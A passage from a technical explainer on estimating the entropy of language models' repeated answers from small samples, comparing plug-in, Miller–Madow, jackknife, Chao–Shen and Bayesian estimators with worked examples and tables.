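| 50% | 5 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.841 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.924 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.469 | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.276 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.469 | 0.385 | 0.397 | 0.385 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.081 | 0.046 | 0.009 | −0.112 |

For an even split, the leading term accounts for most of the bias, even at five samples, and Harris's term covers part of the rest. In the running example, with ten samples and a 10% minority, the prediction using both terms matches the exact average to three decimal places. This is partly luck, because adding the next term of the series would lower the prediction to 0.374, making it too low.

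With five samples and the same 10% minority, Harris's term makes the prediction worse. With a 1% minority and ten samples, the leading term alone gives a bias twice as large as the real one, and adding Harris's term gives a negative average entropy, which is impossible. The expansion works only when errors in the shares are small compared with the probabilities. If an option has a probability of 1%, one "no" in ten answers gives it a share of 10%, so the error is nine times the probability.

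Harris's term contains 1/p_k, so a rare option can make it arbitrarily large, while the actual entropies stay between 0 and log K. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a series of this kind can't give one bound that covers every distribution. The term is also little help as a correction in practice, because it depends on the true probabilities, and a researcher who knew those could calculate the entropy directly. Substituting the observed shares requires dividing by zero whenever an option doesn't appear in the sample.

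The leading term somewhat understates the bias when both answers are reasonably common and badly overstates it when one is very rare. Self-reports often seem to fall into the second case, judging by the near-unanimous answers in earlier studies. N times the probability of the rarest answer is a better guide to which case applies than the number of samples alone. When this product is below about one, the formula gives only a rough idea of the size of the bias.

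### A ceiling set by the number of samples

The sample size also limits how high the plug-in estimate can be. N samples can contain at most N different answers, and the estimate is highest when every answer is different. Each answer then has a share of 1/N, and the estimate equals log N. Since the estimate can't exceed log K either, Paninski gives its range as 0 to the logarithm of the smaller of N and K.

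For yes/no questions, the ceiling matters only when N is 1, where the estimate is always zero. It matters more for longer lists of options. Five samples on a seven-point scale can give at most 2.322 bits, although the true entropy can be as high as 2.807. Normalized entropy, calculated with K = 7, then cannot exceed 0.83, even for a model that picks points uniformly at random.

This limit applies to the five-run emoji test in Zhang and colleagues' paper on model values. They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 at a temperature of 0.2 and give the maximum entropy as ln 5, about 1.609 nats, which depends only on the number of runs. If a model spread its answers evenly over twenty emojis, its true entropy would be 3.00 nats, but the average plug-in estimate from five runs would be 1.48.

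These entropies describe how consistently the models matched emojis to tweets and solved mathematics problems. The paper tests values separately, with survey-style questions and a different measure of spread, so the entropies don't show how much the models' expressed values vary.

Five runs can produce only seven different entropies, one for each way of dividing five answers into groups: 0, 0.500, 0.673, 0.950, 1.055, 1.332 and 1.609 nats. Zhang and colleagues describe the entropies on the emoji task as broadly spread with several peaks, and those on the mathematics task as concentrated near zero. At least some of the peaks probably come from the short list of possible values, and would appear even if the true entropies varied smoothly from tweet to tweet. The paper also found that over half of the emoji queries got inconsistent answers. If anything, this undercounts the queries on which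 the models could vary, because five samples often miss an answer that a model gives 10% of the time. The contrast between the tasks is more reliable than the individual figures, because sampling bias lowers entropy. It can't have created the spread on the emoji task, though it may have hidden some on the mathematics task.

The ceiling applies to the plug-in estimate, not to every method of estimating entropy. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, point out that other methods can often estimate entropy accurately from fewer samples than there are possible answers, even when the sample is far too small to estimate each answer's probability.

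If a researcher groups free-text answers by meaning and keeps finding new groups as the samples accumulate, K grows along with N. Paninski shows that when the two grow in proportion, collecting more data never eliminates the bias of the plug-in estimate.

### Effects on comparisons

Bias would be fairly harmless if it lowered every entropy by the same amount. This can nearly happen when two models answer the same question the same number of times, because the leading term of the bias is the same for both and cancels in the difference. The true entropies of the evenly split model and the 10% model differ by 0.531 bits, while their average estimates differ by 0.539 bits with ten samples and 0.517 bits with five.

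The biases don't cancel if one of the models always gives the same answer. A model that always says "yes" has an entropy of zero, and its estimate has no bias, so the estimated difference between it and the 10% model averages 0.385 bits with ten samples, although the true difference is 0.469. The biases also don't cancel if the sample sizes differ. The estimate for the same 10% model averages 0.316 bits with five samples and 0.385 with ten, so the model would look about a fifth more variable in the larger study. Paninski proves that the size of the bias falls with every added sample unless one answer is certain. On average, the estimated entropy will therefore always be higher in the study with more samples, even if the model hasn't changed.

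Arora and colleagues found unequal bias in a published linguistics study of whether the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives that describe them. The association is the entropy of one variable minus its entropy once the other is known. The second entropy comes from smaller groups of data, so it is too low by more than the first, and the difference is too large. When they repeated the study with a Bayesian estimate instead of the plug-in one, the association fell from 20% to 11% in Italian and from 45% to 35% in Arabic, on a scale from 0% to 100%. It remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages.

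On a single yes/no question, random variation matters much more than bias. For the running example, the standard deviation of the estimate across studies of ten samples is 0.31 bits, nearly four times the bias. Averaging over questions reduces the random error but not the bias. With a hundred independent questions that have the same answer distribution, the standard deviation of the average estimate falls to 0.03 bits, but the bias still makes it 0.084 bits too low. Error bars based only on the variation between questions would then usually exclude the true value. Paninski gives a similar warning about error bars for neuroscience data, where the number of possible responses is often large.

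### Why no formula is unbiased for every model

No formula removes the bias entirely when the number of samples is fixed in advance. Paninski gives a short proof and remarks that information theorists seemed to know this already, but that it didn't appear to be stated in the literature.

Any estimator, however elaborate, is a rule that assigns a number to each possible set of answers. For a yes/no question with N samples, let t_j be the number it assigns to a result with j "no" answers, and let p be the probability of "no". Its average over repeated studies is

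Σ t_j × C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N−j)

Whatever numbers the rule uses, this is a polynomial in p of degree N or less. An unbiased estimator would need that polynomial to equal the entropy at every p, but entropy isn't a polynomial. The slope of the entropy grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas a polynomial's slope stays finite there.

With one sample, the average of any estimator is a straight line in p, so it cannot match the entropy curve, which rises from 0 to 1 bit and falls back to 0. With two samples, the average can be a parabola. For example, an estimator that reports 2 bits if the answers differ and 0 if they agree has an average of 4p(1 − p). This is correct when p is 0%, 50% or 100%, but at 10% it gives 0.36 bits instead of 0.469. Each additional sample allows a polynomial of higher degree, which can follow the curve more closely but never exactly.

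An estimator can still be unbiased for particular distributions. A rule that reports 0.469 bits whatever the answers are is unbiased for the running example, but it is wrong for any distribution with a different entropy. Some other measures of spread have estimators that are unbiased for every distribution. The disagreement rate of a yes/no question is 2p(1 − p), a polynomial of degree two, so two samples are enough to estimate it without bias.

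Paninski shows that if estimates have to stay between 0 and log K, the only estimator that is never too low on average is a useless one that always reports log K. When all the options are equally likely, the true entropy is log K, so the average estimate must be at least log K. No single estimate may exceed log K, so every one must equal it. A model with equally likely options can produce any set of answers, so the estimator must report log K for all of them.

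The bias can be reduced for all distributions at once, but doing so makes individual estimates less reliable. The largest bias of the plug-in estimate is roughly proportional to K/N, and Paninski notes that better-chosen values of t_j can reduce this to roughly K/N². Those values are large and swing between high and low as the count changes, so one different answer can change the estimate a lot. Estimates would be close to the truth when averaged over many studies, but an estimate from any single study would be nearly worthless. Paninski's own estimator therefore minimizes a combined limit on bias and variance, accepting some bias in return for steadier estimates.

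## The Miller–Madow correction and its alternatives

A researcher can add the leading term of the bias back to the plug-in estimate without knowing the model's probabilities. The result is the Miller–Madow estimate:

H_MM = H_plug-in + (K − 1)/(2N) nats

The correction adds 0.72(K − 1)/N bits to the estimate. For nine "yes" answers and one "no", K is 2 and N is 10, so the correction is 0.05 nats, or 0.072 bits, and the estimate rises from 0.469 to 0.541 bits. A model with that entropy says "no" about 12% of the time instead of 10%. Papers often print the formula without its unit, nats, which makes it easy to add 0.05 to a value in bits and get 0.519 instead of 0.541.

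### Options observed or options offered

*Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a study of how spelling relates to sound, points out that the K in Miller's formula is the number of options with some chance of appearing. A researcher who has only the samples doesn't know that number. Counting the options that appeared may give too low a K, because ten samples can easily miss a rare answer, and counting all the options on offer may give too high a K if the model never uses some of them.

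Both versions are called Miller–Madow. Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, count only the categories that appear in the sample, while Jiao and colleagues count every possible category. A paper that reports "Miller–Madow entropy" without giving its K is therefore ambiguous.

The choice makes no difference to the running example, since both options appeared. It matters most when the answers are unanimous. If all ten answers are the same, the observed count is 1, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at zero. Using the offered count instead raises the estimate to 0.072 bits for a yes/no question or 0.433 bits for a seven-point scale. The seven-point figure is almost as high as the plug-in estimate for nine "yes" answers and one "no".

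Neither count handles unanimous answers well. The observed count makes the model look perfectly consistent, which ten samples can't establish. The offered count gives every unanimous question of the same format the same positive entropy, whether the model never says "no" or says it 5% of the time, because the study's design alone determines that value.

On longer scales, whether the correction should count observed or offered options depends on how many points the model uses. Suppose a researcher draws five samples on a five-point scale from a model that uses all five points equally. The true entropy is 2.322 bits, and the plug-in estimate averages 1.614. Counting observed options raises the average to 1.955, and counting offered options raises it to 2.191, which is closer to the true value. But if the model splits evenly between two of the five points, the true entropy is 1 bit, and the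 corrected averages are 0.968 with observed options and 1.409 with offered ones. Self-reports often seem to concentrate on a few answers, so counting observed options is probably the safer default for long scales.

Miller's formula was not meant for samples as small as five answers on a five-point scale. According to *Orthographic depth*, the editor of the volume in which it appeared warned readers not to use it when the numbers of observations and categories are similar.

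### An exact check with five samples

For a yes/no question, the corrected estimate is easy to average over every possible result. With five samples, the correction adds 0.144 bits whenever both answers appear, so the estimate rises from 0.722 to 0.866 bits for a four-to-one split and from 0.971 to 1.115 bits for a three-to-two split. The table gives the averages in bits.

| True share of "no" | True entropy | Plug-in | Miller–Madow, observed options | Miller–Madow, offered options |
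|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.316 | 0.375 | 0.460 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.180 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.144 |

When the correction counts only the options observed in the sample, it removes about 80% of the bias for an evenly split model, 39% when the true share of "no" is 10%, and 16% when the share is 1%. It is therefore weakest when answers are nearly unanimous, as many self-reports seem to be.

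This happens because the correction applies only to studies in which both answers appear. When the true share of "no" is 10%, unanimous studies give estimates of zero, which are too low, and they get no correction. The other estimates are already too high, and the correction raises them further. The average improves because these larger overestimates offset more of the underestimation from the unanimous studies.

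Individual estimates can get worse as a result. Root mean squared error, which combines bias with random variation, is a reasonable measure of how far a single study's estimate tends to be from the truth. The observed-options correction raises this error from 0.41 to 0.46 bits for the 10% model and lowers it slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28 bits, for the evenly split model.

Counting the offered options looks much better when 10% of answers are "no", with an average estimate within 0.01 bits of the true entropy. It does badly when "no" is very rare. At 1%, the average estimate is more than twice the true entropy, and a model that never says "no" appears to vary its answers.

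The offered-options correction also adds the same constant for every question with a given N and K, so it can't change a comparison between two such questions. With ten samples, the average difference in estimated entropy between the 10% model and a model that always says "yes" stays at 0.385 bits when the correction counts offered options. It rises to 0.432 bits when the correction counts observed options, which is closer to the true difference of 0.469.

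Counting the offered options in the correction is more useful when sample sizes differ. For the 10% model, this brings the average estimates with five and ten samples to 0.460 and 0.457 bits, which removes nearly all of the artificial difference. For the model that always says "yes", though, it creates a difference, with estimates of 0.144 bits from five samples and 0.072 bits from ten.

### Estimates above the maximum

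Five "yes" and five "no" answers have a plug-in entropy of 1 bit, the maximum possible for a yes/no question. The Miller–Madow correction raises the estimate to 1.07 bits, so normalized entropy also exceeds 1.

Capping the estimate at 1 bit removes the impossible values but brings back some of the bias, because those values were offsetting estimates that came out too low. For an evenly split model and ten samples, the plug-in estimate averages 0.923 bits, the corrected estimate 0.995, and the corrected estimate with the cap 0.960. With five samples, the cap lowers the corrected average from 0.968 to 0.896, which undoes more than half of the improvement.

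If the estimates will be averaged over many questions, it is better not to cap them, even if one occasionally comes out at 1.07 bits. For a single question, capping is harmless as long as the researcher reports it, because 1.07 bits should only be read as "about as spread out as possible".

### The jackknife

The jackknife estimates the bias without requiring a value for K, by measuring how much the plug-in entropy estimate drops when the sample gets smaller. If the estimate is too low by roughly b/N, then with one answer fewer it is too low by roughly b/(N − 1). The difference is b/(N(N − 1)), and multiplying it by N − 1 gives b/N, the size of the bias in the full sample.

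In the running example, one answer can be left out in ten ways. Leaving out any of the nine "yes" answers gives eight "yes" and one "no", with an entropy of 0.503 bits. Leaving out the "no" gives nine "yes" answers, with an entropy of zero. The average of the ten results is 0.453 bits, which is 0.016 below the full-sample estimate of 0.469. Multiplying the unrounded difference by nine gives a correction of 0.145 bits and a final estimate of 0.614.

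That correction is twice the size of Miller–Madow's. Much of it comes from the one smaller sample that omits the only "no", so the estimate depends heavily on a single answer. If all ten answers are "yes", every smaller sample is unanimous too, and the jackknife estimate is zero.

*Berry-Esseen bounds for estimators of entropy and diversity indices on countable alphabets* (2026) describes Miller–Madow and the jackknife as two widely used bias-corrected estimators. Arora and colleagues note that the jackknife generally reduces bias from order 1/N to at most order 1/N². The two estimators can disagree substantially on sparse data. On an artificial word list in *Orthographic depth*, Miller–Madow gives 0.684 bits and the jackknife gives 1.006.

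### The Chao–Shen coverage adjustment

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published their estimator in 2003 for ecologists, who rarely find every species in a habitat. It makes two adjustments for categories missing from the sample.

The first adjustment uses coverage, the combined probability of all the options that have appeared. The true coverage is unknown, but the number of options that appeared exactly once is a clue to how many others just missed appearing. If f₁ options appeared exactly once, the estimated coverage is 1 − f₁/N. In the running example, "no" appeared once, so the estimate is 0.9. Multiplying the observed shares by 0.9 reduces "yes" from 0.90 to 0.81 and "no" from 0.10 to 0.09, which leaves 0.10 for options that have not yet appeared.

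The second adjustment gives more weight to rare options, to stand in for similar ones that the sample missed. It divides each option's term in the entropy formula by the chance that an option of that size would appear at least once in N samples:

H_CS = −Σ q_k log q_k / (1 − (1 − q_k)^N)

Here q_k is the reduced share of option k. An option with a share of 0.81 is almost certain to appear in ten samples, so its term stays at 0.246 bits. An option with a share of 0.09 has a 61% chance of appearing, so its term rises from 0.313 to 0.512 bits. The two terms add up to 0.758 bits.

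This is far above the plug-in estimate of 0.469 bits, and corresponds to a model that answers "no" about 22% of the time. The method treats the single "no" as evidence that the model has other answers that have not yet appeared. A yes/no question with no refusal category has no other answers, so the true coverage is 100%. With two "no" answers, no option would have appeared exactly once, and the estimate would have been 0.778 bits. Doubling the share of "no" would therefore have raised the estimate by only 0.02 bits.

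The method can be used without knowing how many categories exist. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2024), in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, note that this is particularly useful in ecology. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process* (2026) uses Chao–Shen and Miller–Madow as baselines partly for this reason, since most other methods need a known number of categories or numerical integration.

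### Comparing the methods on a yes/no question

The next table applies all these methods to ten yes/no samples, with values in bits. The first two columns of numbers are estimates from particular results, the next three are averages over all possible results, and the last is the root mean squared error for a model whose true share of "no" is 10%.

| Method | Nine "yes", one "no" | Ten "yes" | Average, 50% "no" | Average, 10% "no" | Average, 1% "no" | Error, 10% "no" |
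|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | | | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.081 | |
| Plug-in | 0.469 | 0 | 0.923 | 0.385 | 0.046 | 0.32 |
| Miller–Madow, observed | 0.541 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.432 | 0.053 | 0.34 |
| Miller–Madow, offered | 0.541 | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.457 | 0.118 | 0.31 |
| Jackknife | 0.614 | 0 | 1.007 | 0.464 | 0.060 | 0.35 |
| Chao–Shen | 0.758 | 0 | 0.939 | 0.508 | 0.073 | 0.38 |

The jackknife's average estimate is very close to the true entropy at 50% and 10%. But in a single study of the 10% model, its error is larger than the plug-in estimate's, and Chao–Shen's is larger still. A researcher with one question and ten answers therefore gains little from any of these methods. They are more useful for averages over many questions, where bias is the larger problem.

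De Gregorio and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ten estimators. They calculated exact results for short binary sequences in which each value could depend on the previous one, by going through every possible sequence. They also simulated cases with 64 possible outcomes and few observations. In these simulations, estimators with more bias usually varied less, and the plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates had the worst bias but the smallest spread for most sample sizes. A Bayesian estimator did best overall in these simulations when the researchers counted both bias and spread.

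All the methods except Miller–Madow with the number of offered options give zero for ten "yes" answers. The others rescale or extrapolate from the variation in the sample, and a unanimous sample has none. A positive estimate from unanimous answers requires an outside assumption, such as the number of options offered or a prior.

### When the list of possible answers is long

The alternatives to Miller–Madow become more attractive as the number of possible answers grows. Arora and colleagues simulated ten samples from each of 1,000 random distributions, for several numbers of categories, and compared the estimators' squared errors. A Bayesian estimator had the lowest error with two categories, Miller–Madow with five, the jackknife with ten, and Chao–Shen with 100 and 1,000. The plug-in estimate never had the lowest error at this sample size. The simulation treated all distributions as equally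 likely, so only about a fifth of the two-category ones were at least as lopsided as nine to one. The ranking may differ for typical self-reports.

Hausser and Strimmer tested nine estimators in four scenarios, each with 1,000 categories and 10 to 10,000 samples. The plug-in and Miller–Madow estimates performed worst in three of the scenarios, and Hausser and Strimmer describe the Miller–Madow correction as not particularly effective. The two estimates were not the worst in the scenario where a few categories had most of the probability, which is the one most like a lopsided self-report. Chao–Shen was among the three best methods in all four scenarios.

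*The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated records of visits to 60 places. The Miller–Madow estimates were still too low, especially when there were few visits.

This problem rarely arises with fixed-option questions, because the researcher wrote the list and knows how many options there are, including a possible refusal. Coverage adjustment is more appropriate when researchers group free-text self-reports by meaning, because they don't know how many groups a larger sample would reveal.

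McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested coverage adjustment on language models. They gave factual questions from four datasets to five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled the answers at temperature 1.0. A classifier put two answers in the same category if each implied the other, so the number of categories was unknown. In one dataset, a question had as many as 722 correct answers. They calculate that ten samples should miss at least one category once there are more than four, if the second category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on.

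Since the true entropy was also unknown, McCabe and colleagues used an estimate from 100 samples as the reference, and measured how far estimates from ten samples fell from it. They compared the plug-in estimate, Chao–Shen and a hybrid of their own. The hybrid keeps Chao–Shen's formula but also uses the similarity between answers to estimate how many categories exist. These are some of the mean squared errors:

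| Dataset and model | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| BioASQ, Mistral-v0.3 (7B) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The plug-in estimates were too low on average. Chao–Shen had a smaller error than the plug-in estimate in all twenty combinations of model and dataset, and the hybrid had the smallest error in every one. The reference probably understates the true entropy too, because its formula has the same downward bias and 100 samples can still miss rare categories. McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that each additional batch of ten samples added little information well before the total reached 100.

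On three questions, the hybrid estimate was about ten times too high, even with all 100 samples. One of the models gave only two categories of answer in those samples, and the second was very rare but appeared among the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05. A fixed yes/no question can produce the same error. If a model answers "no" 1% of the time and one "no" appears among ten samples, Chao–Shen gives 0.758 bits for a true entropy of 0.081. These three questions resemble a lopsided self-report more than the study's other questions do, so the study's favourable averages are weak support for using coverage adjustment on fixed options.

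### Checking whether a correction changes the conclusion

A correction can also serve as a robustness check when the published figures are plug-in estimates. Zhao (2026) used Miller–Madow this way in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, a study of how a model's uncertainty changes as it works through a problem.

Zhao had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solve 300 school mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model completed the solution five times at temperature 0.7, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five final answers. In 221 of the solutions, the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next, and 68.8% of these were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total drop in entropy didn't predict correctness.

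Five samples are few enough for bias to be a concern. If we count only the observed options, the correction is 0.1 nats for two different answers and 0.4 for five. It could create or remove a rise in entropy between steps if the number of different answers changed. Zhao argues that it would not have reversed any classification, because the smallest rise among the 79 solutions was 0.12 nats, while the correction changes by only 0.1 when the number of different answers changes by one.

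That argument leaves out steps where the number of different answers changes by more than one, but a stronger argument covers them. Five answers can produce only seven entropy values, and a higher value never comes from fewer different answers. Adding the correction therefore keeps the seven values in the same order, so it can't turn a fall in entropy into a rise or the reverse.

The guarantee requires five usable answers at every step. Some steps probably had fewer, because Zhao discarded completions that contained no number, and the reported minimum of 0.12 nats doesn't match the gap between any two of the seven values. The order can then change in rare cases. Five answers split 2–2–1 have a higher plug-in entropy than four split 2–1–1 (1.055 against 1.040 nats), but a lower corrected one (1.255 against 1.290). Such cases seem unlikely to account for a gap of 22 percentage points.

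Solutions passed the test less often when more completions were sampled at each step. The share with no rise in entropy fell from 84% with three completions to 74% with five and 70% with ten, although the run with ten covered only 212 problems. The gap in accuracy stayed between 21 and 23 points. Larger samples revealed rises that smaller ones had missed, and no correction to the smaller samples could have identified which solutions had those rises.

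For yes/no self-reports with equal sample sizes, the Miller–Madow correction never changes which of two questions has the higher estimated entropy, but it can when there are more options. Ten answers split 5–4–1 have a plug-in entropy of 1.361 bits, slightly above the 1.357 bits of a 7–1–1–1 split. Applying the correction with only the observed options counted gives 1.505 and 1.573 bits, which reverses the order.

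In one comparison, *Orthographic depth* found a fall in entropy smaller than the 0.034 bits by which the Miller–Madow correction shifted the result, and concluded that this established neither a fall nor a rise. This stricter standard would also be sensible for self-reports. If two models' entropies differ by less than the correction changes that difference, the data don't show which model is more variable.

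## Bayesian estimates of answer entropy

Nearly every correction leaves the entropy estimate at zero when all ten answers are "yes". A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the answer distributions the model might have. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed counts to give the posterior, which describes how plausible each answer distribution is given those counts. Each answer distribution has an entropy, and the estimate is the average of these entropies, weighted by the posterior.

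### The prior as imaginary answers

The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior. For K options, its density at the probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to p₁^(α−1) × … × p_K^(α−1). It has the same effect as adding α imaginary answers to every option before counting the real ones. If n_k of the N real answers fall on option k, the posterior average of that option's probability is

(n_k + α) / (N + Kα)

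The uniform prior (α = 1) treats every answer distribution as equally likely beforehand. It adds one imaginary answer to each option, so nine "yes" answers and one "no" become ten and two, and the estimated share of "no" rises from 10% to 16.7%. With the Jeffreys prior (α = 1/2), the counts become 9.5 and 1.5, and the share is 13.6%. As α approaches zero, the estimates approach the observed shares. In *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek treat these as members of one family, along with α = 1/K, which adds one imaginary answer in total, split evenly among the K options. For a yes/no question, this is the same as the Jeffreys prior.

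*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses such priors for repeated trials with language models. It gives each question a Dirichlet prior with either one imaginary answer per category or the counts from an earlier set of trials. Earlier counts are a sensible prior for self-reports if they come from the same model and wording. Counts from a previous version would be riskier, since the update may have changed the model's answers.

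### Two different estimates from one prior

A researcher can estimate entropy with a Dirichlet prior in two ways, and papers don't always make clear which they used. The first puts the smoothed shares, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, into the entropy formula. The second calculates the entropy of every possible answer distribution and averages these entropies over the posterior. Wolpert and Wolf, in *Estimating Functions of Probability Distributions from a Finite Set of Samples*, point out that the first doesn't give the Bayesian estimate, because the average shares alone don't determine the average entropy.

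They derived the second estimate, the posterior mean, for a uniform prior. The same formula works for any α:

E[H | counts] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (a_k / A) × ψ(a_k + 1) nats

Here a_k = n_k + α is the number of real and imaginary answers on option k, and A = N + Kα is the total. The sum covers all K options, including those that never appeared. The symbol ψ stands for the digamma function, which is the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function, the extension of factorials to fractional numbers. For a whole number m,

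ψ(m + 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m − 0.577

Weighting the posterior by p_k is equivalent to adding one more answer to option k, which makes the average of ln p_k equal to ψ(a_k + 1) − ψ(A + 1). Multiplying this by the average share a_k / A, summing over the options and changing the sign gives the formula.

For nine "yes" answers and one "no" with a uniform prior, a_k is 10 and 2, and A is 12. The constant 0.577 cancels, which leaves

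(1 + … + 1/12) − (10/12)(1 + … + 1/10) − (2/12)(1 + 1/2) = 3.103 − 2.441 − 0.250 = 0.412 nats

or 0.595 bits. The next table gives both kinds of estimate in bits.

| Prior | Nine "yes", one "no": smoothed shares | Nine "yes", one "no": posterior mean | Ten "yes": smoothed shares | Ten "yes": posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 1) | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.414 | 0.363 |
| Jeffreys (α = 1/2) | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.267 | 0.219 |

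Smoothed shares always give the higher value because entropy is concave in the shares. For the nine-to-one result, the Miller–Madow estimate of 0.541 bits lies between the two posterior means.

Wolpert and Wolf also show that the posterior mean minimizes squared error averaged over the prior. This holds for any prior, but it is only as useful as the prior is realistic. If most real models give more lopsided answers than the prior implies, another estimator can do better on them.

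### How much the prior matters after a unanimous result

The nine-to-one estimates differ by 0.08 bits between the two priors, or about 15%. After ten "yes" answers they differ by 0.14 bits, and the uniform prior's estimate is two-thirds higher than the Jeffreys prior's. With α = 0.1 the estimate would be 0.05 bits, and it would approach zero as α does. The ten answers give no reason to prefer one of these values over another. They rule out a model that answers "no" half the time, but they can barely distinguish one that answers "no" 1% of the time from one that never does, so the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

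More samples reduce the absolute difference between the two estimates but not the relative one. After fifty "yes" answers, the uniform prior gives 0.125 bits and the Jeffreys prior 0.069, a ratio of 1.8. After 45 "yes" answers and five "no", the estimates are closer, at 0.502 and 0.480 bits.

The table covers repeated studies of ten yes/no samples each. It gives average estimates for three true shares of "no", then the root mean squared error of a single study for two of those shares, all in bits.

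| Method | Average, 50% "no" | Average, 10% "no" | Average, 1% "no" | Error, 10% "no" | Error, 1% "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True entropy | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.081 | | |
| Plug-in | 0.923 | 0.385 | 0.046 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Posterior mean, uniform | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.386 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys | 0.875 | 0.474 | 0.248 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

When the share of "no" answers is 10%, both Bayesian estimates have clearly smaller errors than the plug-in estimate, and smaller errors than any of the corrections in the previous section. The estimate with the Jeffreys prior also has almost no bias at that share. When the share is 1%, the estimate with the uniform prior is nearly five times the true entropy, and its error is double that of the plug-in estimate.

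If the true entropy is zero, the Bayesian estimate is always too high, because the posterior includes answer distributions with more entropy and none with less. At maximum entropy, the estimate is always too low. Wolpert and Wolf call these biases "edge effects". Near-unanimous self-reports have entropy close to zero, so overestimation is the bigger concern for them.

### Neutral about probabilities, but not about entropy

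The uniform prior gives every answer distribution equal weight, but it still favours high entropy because far more of those distributions have high entropy than low. For a yes/no question, half of the prior's weight falls on entropies above 0.811 bits, and only a fifth falls below 0.469 bits, the entropy in the running example.

The expected entropy before any data is ψ(Kα + 1) − ψ(α + 1) nats. For a uniform prior this simplifies to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which with five options is 1.283 nats out of a maximum of 1.609. A researcher who chooses this prior therefore starts with an expected normalized entropy of about 0.80. Other cases are in the table.

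| Options | Uniform | Jeffreys | α = 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

Archer and colleagues note that the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often treat as objective, is highly informative about entropy. The prior was designed for the probabilities, and entropy is a different quantity calculated from them.

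A prior with the wrong expected entropy would do little harm if it allowed for a wide range of entropies. A uniform prior does this fairly well when there are few options. The standard deviation of normalized entropy is 0.27 for two options and 0.11 for five. With 1,000 options, however, the prior implies an entropy of 9.36 bits with a standard deviation of only 0.02 bits. Nemenman and colleagues conclude that, with many options, fixing α determines the entropy almost completely until the samples cover the distribution well. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) adds that the resulting estimates vary little, so they look certain even when they are wrong.

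The problem appears in the linguistic data that Arora and colleagues reanalysed. The plug-in estimate exaggerated the association between a noun's gender and its adjectives, and a posterior mean with a fixed Dirichlet prior exaggerated it further in six of the seven languages. For Polish, for example, the plug-in estimate was 31%, the fixed prior gave 35%, and a mixture of priors gave 17%.

### Making the prior flat on entropy

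For a yes/no question, a prior can make every entropy from 0 to 1 bit exactly equally likely. Its density is half the steepness of the entropy curve:

½ × |log₂((1 − p)/p)|

The flat-entropy prior gives the most weight to values of p near 0 and 1, and none to an even split. Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues compared it with the uniform prior on a simulated coin in *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, while preparing to measure the entropy of a fly's nerve signals. With few flips, the uniform prior's estimates were off by more than twice their error bars, and were usually too high. The flat-entropy prior's errors were mostly no larger than its error bars, even after one flip.

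With more options, an exactly flat prior is hard to construct. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek found an approximate one by mixing Dirichlet priors with every value of α. When K is large, each of these priors implies a nearly exact entropy, and as α grows that entropy moves from zero to log K. Mixing them in the right proportions therefore covers the whole range about evenly. The weight on each α is the rate at which the expected entropy changes with α:

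K × ψ₁(Kα + 1) − ψ₁(α + 1)

where ψ₁ is the slope of the digamma function. To get an estimate, the researcher calculates the posterior mean for each α, multiplies it by this weight and by the probability of the observed counts under that α, and averages the results numerically. The data can then favour a small α if the answers cluster on a few options, or a large one if they spread out.

The method did well in the cases that fixed priors handle worst. In simulations with 1,000 options, its relative error fell to about 10% by 30 samples for three quite different distributions. It relies mainly on how often samples coincide, which is very informative about entropy even when most options have not yet appeared.

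For a yes/no question, the mixture is less convincing because each Dirichlet prior covers a wide range of entropies and the mixture isn't close to flat. The estimates below are in bits.

| Prior | Nine "yes", one "no" | Ten "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Jeffreys | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Exactly flat on entropy | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek mixture | 0.55 | 0.11 |

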